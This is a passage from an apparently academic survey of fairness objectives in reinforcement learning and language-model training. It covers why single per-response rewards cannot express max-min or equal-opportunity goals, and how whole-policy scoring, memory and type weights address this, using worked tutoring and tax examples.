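Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result. Suppose there are several rewards, and an objective ranks policies using only their returns on each. Here, each reward could be the outcome of one type, so that the returns are $J_1,\dots,J_k$. Their Theorem 1 says that if any single Markovian reward produces the same policy order, then so does a weighted sum

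$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t J_t(\pi)$$

with fixed weights. The objective depends only on the type returns, so the single reward's return cannot change unless at least one of them does. A linear function with this property must be a weighted sum of the type returns.

They then apply the theorem to the objective of maximising the lowest return and conclude that no single reward can express it unless one of the original rewards has the lowest return under every policy, in which case the others don't affect the objective.

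The exception should be slightly wider. Suppose type 1's return can be anything from 0 to 10, and type 2's return is always 2.5 plus half of type 1's. Type 1 is worse off when its return is below 5, and type 2 is worse off when type 1's return is above 5. But the two returns always rise together, so ranking policies by type 1's return alone also ranks them correctly by the lower of the two returns. The negative result therefore holds only if some policies help one type at the other's expense.

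Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Harsanyi assumed that each individual and the group as a whole rank risky prospects by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. It follows that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. In the machine-learning version, types replace individuals and the single reward replaces the group's utility. Their theorem needs a separate proof because there may be infinitely many possible outcomes and policies can produce only some of the conceivable lotteries over them.

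Someone who wants to maximise the minimum of type means can accept Harsanyi's indifference condition, because the objective depends only on each type's expected outcome. They must reject the assumption that the group maximises expected utility. That assumption includes independence, the principle that replacing one option in a lottery with an equally good one does not change how good the lottery is. "Always A" and "always B" are equally good by the minimum of type means, so under independence a coin toss between A and B should be no better than a coin toss between B and B, but the first scores 6 and the second scores 2.

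A defender of independence would say that a lottery cannot be better than all of its prizes. This is persuasive if one coin toss settles the tutor's style for every class, because one type will then do badly everywhere. It is less persuasive if the tutor tosses the coin separately for each of a thousand classes, because the two types will then probably do about equally well across the school system, which neither of the original policies would achieve.

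Training on average reward assumes independence, whether or not the developer has considered the argument. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to identify every condition a goal must meet for maximising total reward to capture it. Abel and Ho (2026) summarise the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They write that a Markovian reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility, which include independence, and a fifth axiom about how preferences behave over time.

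### Applying the test to each objective

The mean of rank minima fails for the same reason as the minimum of type means. Suppose that all students of a type gain the same amount from a given style. If the tutor always uses A, type 2 is worse off at every rank and the objective is 2. Under the coin toss, half the students of each type gain 10 and half gain 2. Both types therefore have 2 at every rank in the lower half and 10 at every rank in the upper half, and the mean of the rank minima is 6. (The ranks here reflect the luck of the coin, which Roemer's method counts as effort.)

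The formula can be rewritten to show where the non-linearity comes from. If outcomes are never negative,

$$W(\pi)=\int_0^\infty \min_t P_t(\text{outcome}>z;\pi)\,dz,$$

where $P_t$ is the share of type $t$ whose outcome exceeds the threshold $z$. Those shares are linear in the policy, because mixing two policies averages them. The minimum is not. Mixing therefore never brings $W$ below the weighted average of the two policies' scores, and sometimes raises it above both. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, study a broad class of goals that are curved functions of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. They show that rewards that stay the same over time cannot express such goals.

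A score for single responses also cannot express a requirement that both types have equal returns, since the coin toss meets it but neither style does on its own. Replacing the requirement with a numerical measure of fairness does not help. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) measures fairness by the average impact of decisions on each group, using either the absolute gap between groups or the lowest group average. The absolute gap is 8 for A, 8 for B and 0 for the coin toss, so a reward would again have to rank a mixture above both its parts.

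Developers often want to maximise one thing while keeping another above a limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that most problems are easiest to specify with multiple objectives. Suppose the tutor should maximise type 1's average gain while ensuring that type 2 gains at least 5 points on average. The best policy uses style A in 62.5% of classes, which gives type 1 a gain of 7 and type 2 a gain of 5. As the share of classes taught with A goes from 0% to 100%, the average of a fixed reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat, so it cannot peak at 62.5%. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward cannot express such a constrained objective unless all policies meet the limit, none exceeds it, or the two goals rank policies identically.

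Equal true positive rates can be tested on the college with 40 places, 60 qualified applicants of type A and 20 of type B. Admitting 40 from A and none from B gives true positive rates of 67% for A and 0% for B. Admitting 20 from each gives 33% and 100%. If the college tosses a coin each year to choose between these policies, both rates average 50%, so the mixture meets the criterion although neither policy does. A score for individual admissions can't rank the mixture above both policies, because the mixture's expected score is the average of theirs.

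This criterion is closely related to equality of type returns. The share of a group who are both qualified and accepted equals the share who are qualified multiplied by the true positive rate. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) uses this identity to connect the criterion to maximising the minimum. Equal true positive rates and equal type returns are the same requirement if all groups have the same share of qualified people and the return is 1 for a qualified person who is accepted and 0 for everyone else.

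A score for single responses also can't express some rules about equal treatment, even among policies that never randomise. Suppose the tutor now teaches students individually but must use the same style, A or B, for both types. Two policies are acceptable (A for both, or B for both) and two are not. The acceptable pair's total reward equals the unacceptable pair's, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markovian reward captures certain sets of acceptable behaviours or certain rankings of behaviours. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

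### When an ordinary reward is enough

These results concern the ranking of all policies, but a developer may care only about the best one. Skalse and Abate show that a reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current situation. The reward is 0 for the actions the policy would take and −1 for all others. However, a developer must already know the best policy to write this reward, and would then have less need for training.

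Training also rarely finds the best policy for a complex task, so Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should rank imperfect policies correctly too. Subramani, Williams and colleagues agree. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they use policy orders to compare 17 ways of specifying objectives. They point out that many methods for learning rewards from people assume the reward is Markovian. If that assumption is wrong, the learned reward will be wrong however accurate the human judgements are.

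When the best policy is random, a plain reward cannot make it the only optimum. A coin toss between A and B is optimal only if the reward scores them equally, and then every policy is optimal, including "always A". This problem affects type weights chosen to recover the best policy, which a later section covers.

The penalty for departing from the reference model is not linear in the policy, so adding it can make a mixture of styles optimal. Suppose the reference model uses style A in 80% of classes. If the reward gives style B a lead of $\beta\ln 4$, or about $1.4\beta$, the penalised optimum is an even split. In this symmetrical example, the penalised score also ranks all other mixtures in the same order as the minimum of type means. With less symmetrical returns, the developer can still choose a lead that makes the best mixture optimal, but the penalised score will generally rank the other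 mixtures in the wrong order. Subramani and colleagues treat objectives with such penalties as a separate formalism, and prove that they can express some tasks that ordinary rewards cannot.

An ordinary reward produces the right policy order if the same type is worst off under every available policy. The minimum of type means is then that type's average outcome. For the mean of rank minima, the type must also be worst off at every rank, as the poor are in the health-budget example. In that example, a reward equal to life expectancy for a poor patient and zero for a rich patient would be enough.

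This shortcut is risky if more policies later become available. Suppose the ministry were allowed to spend different amounts on rich and poor patients with the same disease. Maximising a reward based only on poor patients' life expectancy would then end all spending on cancer among the rich. Compared with the budget that maximises the minimum of type means, the poor would gain about five hours of life each and the rich would lose more than six years. The rich would then be the worst-off type, but the reward would still exclude their life expectancy.

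A reward can also express the goal of narrowing the gap between two types if the same type is ahead under every policy. It adds the outcomes of the type that is behind and subtracts those of the type that is ahead. But taking a point from the better-off type then raises the reward as much as giving a point to the worse-off type, so the reward encourages levelling down.

Often the types do not conflict. If the tutor can adapt to each student's type, it can use A for type 1 and B for type 2, and both will gain 10 points. No other policy is better for either type, so this one is optimal for any objective that rises with every type's return, including the plain sum. A developer can then train on the sum without choosing between theories of justice. Conflict returns if something is scarce, such as a teacher's time or a health budget. The penalty for departing from the reference model can also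 create scarcity, because the policy has to divide a limited amount of change between the types, and a sum and a minimum would divide it differently.

### Adding memory

Skalse and Abate's theorem assumes a fixed set of situations. Several later papers expand that set by adding to each situation a record of what each person or group has received so far. The same action can then earn different rewards depending on who has received less.

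Suppose the tutor gives two lessons to the same class, and the reward for each lesson is the increase in the lower of the two types' running totals. After a first lesson in style A, the totals are 10 and 2, so the reward is 2. A second lesson in style A would bring the totals to 20 and 4 and earn another 2, while a lesson in style B would bring both to 12 and earn 10. The rewards always add up to the lower final total, so ordinary training on the enlarged situation favours alternating the styles.

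Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction with a welfare function that gives the lowest totals the most weight. They prove that the rewards add up to the expected welfare of the final totals. But their stated goal is the welfare of the expected totals, which they describe as necessary for fair treatment. If the welfare function is the minimum, for example, a coin toss for a single lesson has an expected welfare of 2, while the welfare of its expected totals is 6.

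*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit is general. Even with running totals added, a reward can reproduce an objective only if the objective is the expected value of some function of the final total. One of the paper's counterexamples is the goal of bringing the distribution of outcomes as close as possible to an even split between 0 and 1. Always getting 0 and always getting 1 are equally far from the target, but a coin toss between them matches it exactly. The example of the two teaching styles has the same structure.

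Memory also has to be practical. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) prove that a finite memory can track how well each person is doing only if that measure takes finitely many values and follows a sufficiently regular pattern. A count that can grow forever does not meet these conditions, but a finite memory can track it if the process has limited length. In one of their simulations, a bank remembered how many loans it had made to each of two groups and was penalized at each step in proportion to the gap between the two counts. All the methods they tested met the bank's profit target, but the gap depended on what the bank stored and how it learned.

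Vamplew and Foale point out that a deployed system needs to keep its memory up to date. In their example, chance first gives 4 points to one of two goals, and the agent then chooses which goal gets another 4. An agent that sees the first result can always bring both goals to 4, but one that cannot see it will choose wrongly half the time, so the lower total averages only 2. A reward model that predicts the average first result does not help the agent choose, because it predicts 2 points for each goal. If the agent will not see results after deployment, it should instead take a safer option that gives 3 points to each goal. Similarly, a tutor policy trained with running totals would need students' types and exam results for as long as it was in use.

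A score with memory comes closer to the original objective when the record covers many people. Suppose a developer scores a batch of classes by the lower of the two types' average gains in that batch. The coin toss has an expected score of 2 for a batch of one class, 4 for two, about 5.7 for 100 and about 5.97 for 10,000. "Always A" and "always B" score 2 whatever the batch size. With large batches, average scores therefore rank the three policies almost as the minimum of type means does, but the developer is then scoring the policy's results across a population instead of a single response.

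## Scoring the whole policy instead of each response

Training can preserve an objective that protects the worst-off type if the non-linear step comes last. The developer first estimates each type's average outcome over many responses, then uses a non-linear function to combine the averages into one number. Because that number scores the policy as a whole, it can rank a mixture of two policies above both of them.

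### A return for each type

The reward model still takes one response at a time, but it predicts an outcome for the person who receives it. The developer averages these predictions separately for each type, which gives a list of type returns, $J(\pi)=(J_1(\pi),\dots,J_k(\pi))$. A function $F$ then turns the list into a score for the policy, $F(J(\pi))$. If $F$ is the minimum, this score is the minimum of type means.

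Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this structure for any automated system that affects several people or groups. Weng pointed out a debatable feature of the minimum, which is that it prefers giving everyone 1 to giving one person 0 and everyone else 100. The generalised Gini function is less extreme. It sorts the returns from worst to best, $J_{(1)}\le\dots\le J_{(k)}$, and gives the worst the largest weight:

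$$G_w(J)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,J_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>w_k>0.$$

With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, "always A" and "always B" both score 4.67 and the coin toss scores 6. Moving a point from the better-off type to the worse-off one raises the score if they are more than a point apart. Levelling down lowers the score because every weight is positive. The function approaches the minimum as the first weight approaches 1, and a plain average across the types as the weights become equal.

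The function is anonymous between types but not between people, so it can distinguish the two four-person societies from the background section. Society X has type returns of 5 and 5 and scores 5, while society Y has type returns of 0 and 10 and scores 3.33. The function also ignores the size of each type, so even with equal weights, a type containing 1% of the population counts as much as one containing half of it. A utilitarian would reject this.

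Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, favour a third function, Nash welfare, which multiplies the returns together. They prove that only Nash welfare and its rescalings satisfy four axioms. One axiom requires the ranking of two policies to depend only on the ratio of each party's return under one policy to its return under the other. This is attractive when the parties' returns are on scales that can't be compared. But Roemer's approach assumes that outcomes are comparable, and Nash welfare doesn't use that information. It scores returns of 10 and 2 the same as returns of 5 and 4.

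Roemer's preferred objective, the mean of rank minima, requires a longer list because it depends on how outcomes vary within each type. To use the threshold formula in the previous section, we need to estimate the share of each type whose outcome exceeds each of a series of thresholds. In the earlier example of crossing curves, half of type 1 get 0 and half get 10, while everyone in type 2 gets 5. The lowest share is one half (type 1) for thresholds between 0 and 5, and zero (type 2) for thresholds between 5 and 10. Multiplying each lowest share by the width of its range and adding the results gives 5 × 1/2 + 5 × 0 = 2.5, which is the mean of the rank minima.

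### Training on sorted returns

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, adapted three standard algorithms to the generalised Gini function. Two of them adjust the policy directly. One of these is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which developers also use to train language models. The adapted versions repeat four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a separate reward for each user.
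2. Estimate each user's expected return with a neural network called a critic, averaging over the situations in which tasks begin.
3. Sort the estimates and give the largest weight to the user with the lowest one.
4. Adjust the policy to increase the weighted sum of returns.

Each update uses an ordinary weighted reward, but the weights swap when the other type of user becomes worse off. Suppose the tutor uses style A in 80% of classes, so that type 1 gains 8.4 points and type 2 gains 3.6. Type 2 receives the larger weight, and the update makes style A less common. If A's share falls below half, type 1 becomes worse off and updates make style A more common again. Training therefore settles around an even split, which no fixed pair of weights could make the only optimum.

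The third algorithm, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns the value of each action and takes the best one. It applies the Gini function before averaging over what might happen next, so it maximises only a lower bound on the intended objective. It also learns a deterministic policy, although a randomised one may be fairer.

Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms on three simulations: managing populations of sea otters and the abalone they eat, controlling traffic lights for four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. They ran the first two 50 times and the third 20 times. Every adapted algorithm had a higher Gini score and less inequality than its original version, usually with a lower average. The DQN version did well with the two species but worse than the random policies at the traffic lights. In Weng's earlier traffic pilot, the average wait rose only from 420.72 to 427.05 time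 steps, and waiting times became much more equal between lanes.

### Averaging first or aggregating first

A developer could instead apply the same function $F$ to each response before averaging. In the two-style example, with the minimum as $F$, every policy then scores 2, whereas averaging first gives the coin toss a score of 6. For any concave $F$, such as the minimum or the generalised Gini function, expected welfare (the average of $F$) is never more than the welfare of expected returns ($F$ of the averages). The two are always equal only if $F$ is a weighted sum with fixed weights, as it is for a utilitarian.

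*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) matches each order to a kind of situation. A company that processes thousands of videos a day cares about average speed and power use, so it should average first. A patient who has a treatment once cares about the result of that one treatment, so $F$ should apply to each complete history. A third option applies $F$ at every step, which suits harms such as car crashes, because many light bumps do not add up to one serious collision. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) also bases the choice on whether people's welfare depends on one run of a policy or many.

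Several timescales can matter at once. Mertens and colleagues imagine three workers sharing three toxic tasks. The least skilled worker receives a dose of about 56 from a day on the worst task and 8 from a day on the mildest. If that worker spends one day on the worst task and 29 on the mildest, the monthly total is 288, which is below the 400 around which their formula for monthly harm rises fastest. But the dose of 56 on the worst day is more than twice the corresponding level for daily harm, which is 25. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer should limit both daily and monthly doses, and that existing methods handle only one timescale at a time. A school system could face the same problem if its students compete for both class scholarships and national jobs.

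The order also determines whether a policy needs memory. In their 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues prove that when averaging comes first, there is always an optimal policy without memory, though it may have to randomise. They also show that a policy can be optimal at the start and stop being optimal partway through. With the coin-tossing tutor, for example, type 2 has reason to ask for another toss once the coin has landed on style A for a class.

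When $F$ applies to complete histories, the best action depends on what each party has received so far. Siddique and colleagues (2026) use this fact in an inference-time method that makes an already trained policy fairer.

The method leaves the original policy frozen. The developer runs that policy with a little random exploration and trains a second network, QFair, on the recorded histories. QFair estimates how much each action $a$ will eventually add to welfare, given the situation $s$ and the running totals $R$. During use, the system chooses actions with probability proportional to

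$$\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda Q(s,R,a)},$$

where $Q$ is QFair's estimate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because QFair's training rewards add up to expected welfare, it too targets only a lower bound on the stated goal.

The table gives average results for PPO in two grid worlds. In one, an agent collects three resources in a maze of four rooms. In the other, it harvests four crops that regrow at different speeds.

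| Simulation | Policy | Total reward | Lowest return | Highest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Original | 290 | 0.03 | 263 |
| Four rooms | Steered by QFair | 296 | 0.22 | 208 |
| Four rooms | Trained on the Gini function | 280 | 57 | 146 |
| Harvest | Original | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Harvest | Steered by QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Harvest | Trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |

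Steering raised total reward and reduced overall inequality, but it barely helped the worst-off resource. This is probably in part because QFair scores each action as if the original policy will take over afterwards. Reaching a neglected crop may take several unusual moves in a row, and the first would then appear to have no value. Steering worked better with the otters and abalone, where it produced the highest minimum population of any method. Training on the Gini function was also unreliable. With another algorithm, A2C, the trained agent harvested almost only one crop.

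### Fairness that depends on history

In the two-lesson example from the previous section, using each style once brings both types to 12. A tutor that chooses a style by coin toss before each lesson achieves this only half the time. Otherwise, one type ends with 4, so the lower total averages 8. To guarantee 12, the tutor must remember which style it used first, or at least know which lesson it is teaching.

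A policy's fairness may depend on when people receive benefits as well as on the final totals. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. In the first, country A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months, and country B receives the same in each of the last two. In the second, both countries receive 10,000 doses every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, people in country B wait two months for their first doses.

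Their framework has three parts: a status function that measures how well each party is doing at a given moment, an aggregation function that turns a series of these measurements into a score, and a filter that selects the moments to count. Different filters and aggregation functions produce four kinds of fairness:

- Long-term fairness counts only the end of the process.
- Periodic fairness counts regular intervals, such as the end of each month.
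- Anytime fairness counts every step.
- Bounded fairness counts moments that meet some condition, such as the delivery of another million doses.

If the score is the lower country's running total, both vaccine plans get 40,000 for long-term fairness. Adding up the monthly scores gives 60,000 for the first plan and 100,000 for the second. A policy's score is its expected welfare, the average over possible histories. Tossing a coin to decide which country goes first would therefore not improve the first plan's score.

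Memory slows learning because the agent must learn what to do for every combination of situation and past totals. Alamdari and colleagues' algorithm, FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories), reuses each experience many times. After a real step, it calculates what the reward and the new totals would have been if the earlier totals had been different, and learns from these imagined cases too. This requires only the rules for updating the memory and calculating the reward.

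One test of FairQCM used a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Five customers come to the counter with different probabilities, and a doughnut given to an absent customer goes to waste. The reward increases with each customer's total, but by less for each extra doughnut. FairQCM scored higher than the other learning methods, which included agents that stored the same totals without simulating alternatives and a recurrent network that had to learn what information to store. It also scored highest in a lending simulation.

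Imagined totals are harder to use in tutoring because what students have already learned affects how much they gain from the next lesson, whereas a customer's past doughnuts do not affect who comes to the counter next. The developer would have to model the effect of past learning separately before changing the remembered totals.

### A regulator for many overlapping groups

Keeping one return per group becomes impractical when groups overlap. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a parent attended university, define more than a million groups if every combination of them counts. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, avoid listing them all by setting up a game between two algorithms. A learner looks for the policy with the highest reward, and a regulator searches for the group that the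 policy treats worst and increases that group's weight in the reward. (These weights are Lagrange multipliers, which the next section covers.)

In their simplest version, FairFictRL, each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. Suppose the tutor must give both types at least 5 points on average. If the learner begins with style A, the regulator adds weight to type 2 until the learner switches to B, then adds weight to type 1. The final output is a mixture of all the policies the learner has tried. It meets the requirement if it uses style A between 37.5% and 62.5% of the time. FairFictRL is guaranteed to reach a solution only in the limit, and in the worst case it can be exponentially slow. Eaton and colleagues prove faster convergence for other versions when the groups have a suitable structure, for example when they are defined by combinations of yes-or-no characteristics.

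In their small experiment, an agent moved around a network of nodes divided into three groups. It received a reward of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 per step, depending on the node's group. Without a regulator, the best policy was to go to a node in the group with the highest reward and stay there. With a regulator that required an average reward of at least 0.04 per step for each group, all three groups reached the minimum within a few rounds. Ignoring travel time, this minimum reduces the best possible total reward from 0.3 to 0.2 per step. The experiment did not test overlapping groups, which Eaton and colleagues designed the method to handle.

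An equal-opportunity version would need to address two details. First, Eaton and colleagues add up a group's rewards without dividing by its size, so a small group can look badly off just because it is small. Type returns avoid this because they are averages. Second, every policy in a mixture may treat some group badly, even if the mixture as a whole meets the minimum. Eaton and colleagues suggest penalising each policy's shortfalls without giving credit for its surpluses. A mixture of "always A" and "always B" would then fall 3 points short of the 5-point minimum, whichever policy was drawn.

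### Language models and the cost of estimating returns

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest test on language models, using GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. The method groups people by preference, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the policy to maximise the lowest group's expected reward. In a GPT-2 experiment with film reviews, the majority wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. Training on a single reward model produced very positive text and ignored concision. Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones.

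These groups consist of people with similar tastes, who may have had very different upbringings, so they are not types in Roemer's sense. The reward also measures how much people like a response, not whether it improves their lives. A tutor trained this way could please students from every background and still leave some of them far behind in exams.

*GTAlign* (2025) also trains language models on a non-linear reward, but it combines the welfare of the user and the model within each response. Its Cobb-Douglas reward, a product of powers of the two welfare levels, produced higher social welfare than a linear combination. The reward is still one number per response, so it has the same limits as average reward. The experiments on generalised Gini training, QFair, FairQCM and FairFictRL used small simulated tasks. Eaton and colleagues name human feedback as a future application.

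Scoring whole policies takes a lot of computation. *MPO* (2025) criticises the max-min method for unstable training, for needing several reward models and for computationally intensive reinforcement learning. Some of the instability comes from the objective itself, because training can reverse direction whenever a different type becomes the worst off. The generalised Gini function softens these reversals. When the tutor splits evenly between its two styles, the push towards either style is a third as strong with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 as with the minimum.

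Estimates for rare types are noisy. Suppose exam gains vary with a standard deviation of 15 points within each type, and one type makes up 1% of users. A batch of 1,000 responses includes about ten of its members, so the standard error of its estimated return is 4.7 points. Reducing that to one point would take 225 members, or 22,500 responses. With the 1,152 types in the Swedish income study, reaching the same precision for every type would take at least 259,200 responses.

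Noise also biases the minimum downwards. If ten types had equal true returns and each estimate had a standard error of 4.7 points, the lowest estimate would on average be about 7 points too low. Training would then favour whichever type scored lowest by chance in that batch. A developer can reduce the noise by averaging over several batches, but the estimates then lag behind the changing policy. The developer can also sample rare types more often, which does not distort type returns because each is an average within one type. With a batch of 1,000 divided equally among ten types, each estimate would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

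If a reward model consistently overestimates the gains of a rare type of student, larger samples cannot correct the error. The regulator would overlook these students, and the policy could score well while they continued to fail their exams.

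## Turning the objective into weights on each type

Standard software for training language models takes one reward per response and has no step for estimating and sorting type returns. A developer can still use it by giving each type a numerical weight (its type weight), multiplying each type's outcomes by that weight, and adding up the results. The weights are hard to choose because the right ones depend on the policy that training will produce.

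### Weights at the current policy

Suppose the objective is a function $F$ of the type returns. The weight on type $t$ is the amount by which the objective rises when that type's return rises by one point, starting from the current policy $\pi_n$:

$$w_t=\frac{\partial F}{\partial J_t}\bigg|_{J(\pi_n)},\qquad r_w(x,y)=\sum_t w_t\,o_t(x,y).$$

Here $o_t(x,y)$ is the predicted average outcome of response $y$ for people of type $t$. If each response reaches only one person, the developer multiplies that person's outcome by $w_t/f_t$, where $f_t$ is the type's share of users. For example, if two types have equal weight and one makes up 10% of users, each member of that type counts nine times as much as a member of the other.

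The developer estimates each type's return, calculates the weights, trains on the weighted reward with the usual penalty, and repeats. In the tutoring example, style A raises the two types' results by 10 and 2 points, and style B raises them by 2 and 10. Suppose the reference model uses A in 80% of classes, so that the types gain 8.4 and 3.6 points, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 1. If the objective is the sum of the logarithms of the returns, which ranks policies as Nash welfare does, each type's weight is one divided by its return. The weights are 0.12 and 0.28, so a point for type 2 counts 2.3 times as much as a point for type 1.

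Training to the end on these weights cuts the use of A to 53%. The types are then almost level, so the new weights are almost equal, and a second full round of training raises the use of A to 78%. It settles near the true optimum of 67% only after dozens of rounds. If the objective is the minimum of type means, it never settles, because all the weight jumps from one type to the other. Changing the weights a little at a time fixes this.

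The developer must also hold the weights fixed within each round. If the training software treated them as part of what it was maximising, the weighted sum in this example would be $J_1/J_1+J_2/J_2=2$ for every policy, so the tutor would learn nothing.

### Why some fixed weights work

Once training has settled, the final weights are enough to reproduce the result in a single run. Suppose $\pi^*$ maximises $F(J(\pi))$ minus the penalty, and mix into it a small share $\varepsilon$ of any other policy $\pi$. To a first approximation, the objective changes by

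$$\varepsilon\sum_t w_t\,\big(J_t(\pi)-J_t(\pi^*)\big),$$

with the weights calculated at $\pi^*$. The weighted reward changes by exactly the same amount, and so does the penalty. No small change can improve on $\pi^*$ under the original objective, so none can improve on it under the weighted reward either. The weighted reward is linear in the policy and the penalty is strictly convex, which means that their difference has a single peak. A policy that no small change improves must be at that peak, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum of the weighted reward.

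This argument requires $F$ to be smooth at $\pi^*$, and the minimum of type means is not smooth where two types tie. Concavity guarantees that, at a tie, $\pi^*$ is still optimal for at least one set of non-negative weights on the tied types that add up to one. It also guarantees the converse, that a policy optimal for the weights computed from it is optimal for the objective. Without concavity, recomputing the weights can settle on a policy that is only locally optimal.

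For the tutor, the policy that maximises the minimum of type means minus the penalty is an even mixture of the styles. Both types gain 6 points and the penalty is 0.22. As in the earlier example of the penalty, an ordinary reward produces that mixture if B leads A by $\ln 4\approx1.39$ points, which cancels the reference model's four-to-one preference for A. Each point of weight moved from type 1 to type 2 changes the lead by 16, so the weights must be 0.5 ∓ 0.087:

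$$w_1\approx0.413,\qquad w_2\approx0.587.$$

Style A then scores $10(0.413)+2(0.587)\approx5.31$ and style B scores $2(0.413)+10(0.587)\approx6.69$.

The mean of rank minima also reduces to a reward, but with a curve for each type instead of a single weight. The threshold formula counts only the type with the smallest share of people above each threshold. In the earlier example of crossing curves, that was type 1 up to 5 points and type 2 from 5 to 10, so the reward counts type 1's outcomes only up to 5 points and type 2's only beyond 5. Under the current policy, this reward averages 2.5, the same as the objective.

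Xiong and Singh (2025) turn the search for weights into a training method for language models in *Projection Optimization*. The developer specifies a target set of acceptable returns, such as those in which nobody falls below a floor. In each round, the method finds the point in the set nearest to the current returns (net of the penalty) and weights each return by its distance from that point. If two types are 1 and 2 points short of the floor, the second gets twice the weight of the first. When groups of users disagree about how to combine the returns, the method can aim for the overlap of their target sets.

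Most rounds need hardly any training, because the optimum for a weighted reward has a simple form when the weights add up to one. If $\pi_t$ is the policy trained for type $t$ alone, the combined optimum is proportional to

$$\prod_t \pi_t(y\mid x)^{w_t},$$

a result that Xiong and Singh take from earlier work. A tutor trained only for type 1 would use A about 12,000 times for each use of B, and one trained only for type 2 would use B about 750 times for each use of A. Combining them with exponents of 0.413 and 0.587 gives an even split. Their own rewards measure qualities such as safety and helpfulness. Applying the method to types would take one trained policy per type, which is cheap for two types and prohibitive for a thousand.

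### The same reward on another reference model

Suppose another developer downloads the weighted reward and uses it to train a reference model that already splits its classes evenly between the styles. B's lead of 1.39 points multiplies the odds of B by four, and this reference model has no preference for A to offset that. The use of A falls to 20%, the type returns become 3.6 and 8.4, and the minimum of type means drops from 6 to 3.6. After training, the tutor is as unfair as the first reference model was, but in the opposite direction.

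Changing the penalty has a similar effect. The table shows the weights the objective requires in four setups, and what happens if the developer reuses the weights 0.413 and 0.587.

| Reference model's use of A | $\beta$ | Weights required | Use of A with the old weights | Lower type return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.413, 0.587 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 20% | 3.6 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.491, 0.509 | Almost 0% | 2.0 |
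| 80% | 10 | 0, 1 | 78% | 3.8 |

In the last row, the penalty is so strong that even putting all the weight on type 2 only reduces the use of A to 64%. This is the best available policy under the penalty, with a minimum of 4.9.

The weights are therefore specific to one training setup. A developer who wants others to reuse the work should share the objective and the separate outcome predictions, so that they can recalculate the weights for their own model. Someone who inspected the reward also could not tell which objective its designer had in mind. The best policy for the generalised Gini function with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 is also an even split, so the same 0.413 and 0.587 produce it too.

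### Starting from the weights

*Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory* (Saez and Stantcheva, 2013) skips the objective and starts with the weights, where each person's weight is the value society places on giving them one more dollar. A small tax reform that leaves revenue unchanged is desirable if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses, and a tax system is locally optimal if no such reform is desirable. The weights can depend on anything society considers relevant, including family background and what people would have done without the tax.

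Roemer's principle can be represented by comparing the consumption of people who hold the same earnings rank within their own backgrounds. Anyone who consumes no more than the average at that rank gets a weight of 1, and everyone else gets 0. If the government taxes income without regard to background, people from advantaged backgrounds consume more at every rank, so all the weight falls on people from disadvantaged ones. The average weight of people above a given income then depends on what share of them come from disadvantaged backgrounds.

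Saez and Stantcheva calculated these averages for the United States, counting people as disadvantaged if their parents earned less than the median. The results are illustrative because they depend on an assumption about how strongly earnings respond to taxes. Weights are relative to a population average of 1.

| Income percentile | Share above it from a disadvantaged background | Average weight above it, equal opportunity | Average weight above it, utilitarian | Marginal tax rate, equal opportunity | Marginal tax rate, utilitarian |
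|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 37.3% | 0.746 | 0.574 | 45% | 58% |
| 90th | 23.6% | 0.472 | 0.255 | 34% | 42% |
| 99th | 17.0% | 0.340 | 0.077 | 46% | 54% |
| 99.9th | 16.5% | 0.330 | 0.016 | 47% | 56% |

The recommended taxes at each of these incomes are lower under equal opportunity than under utilitarianism. A utilitarian gives almost no weight to another dollar for the very rich, because they hardly need it. Equal opportunity bases the weight on the share of them who overcame a disadvantaged start, which is about one in six and almost the same at the 99.9th percentile as at the 99th.

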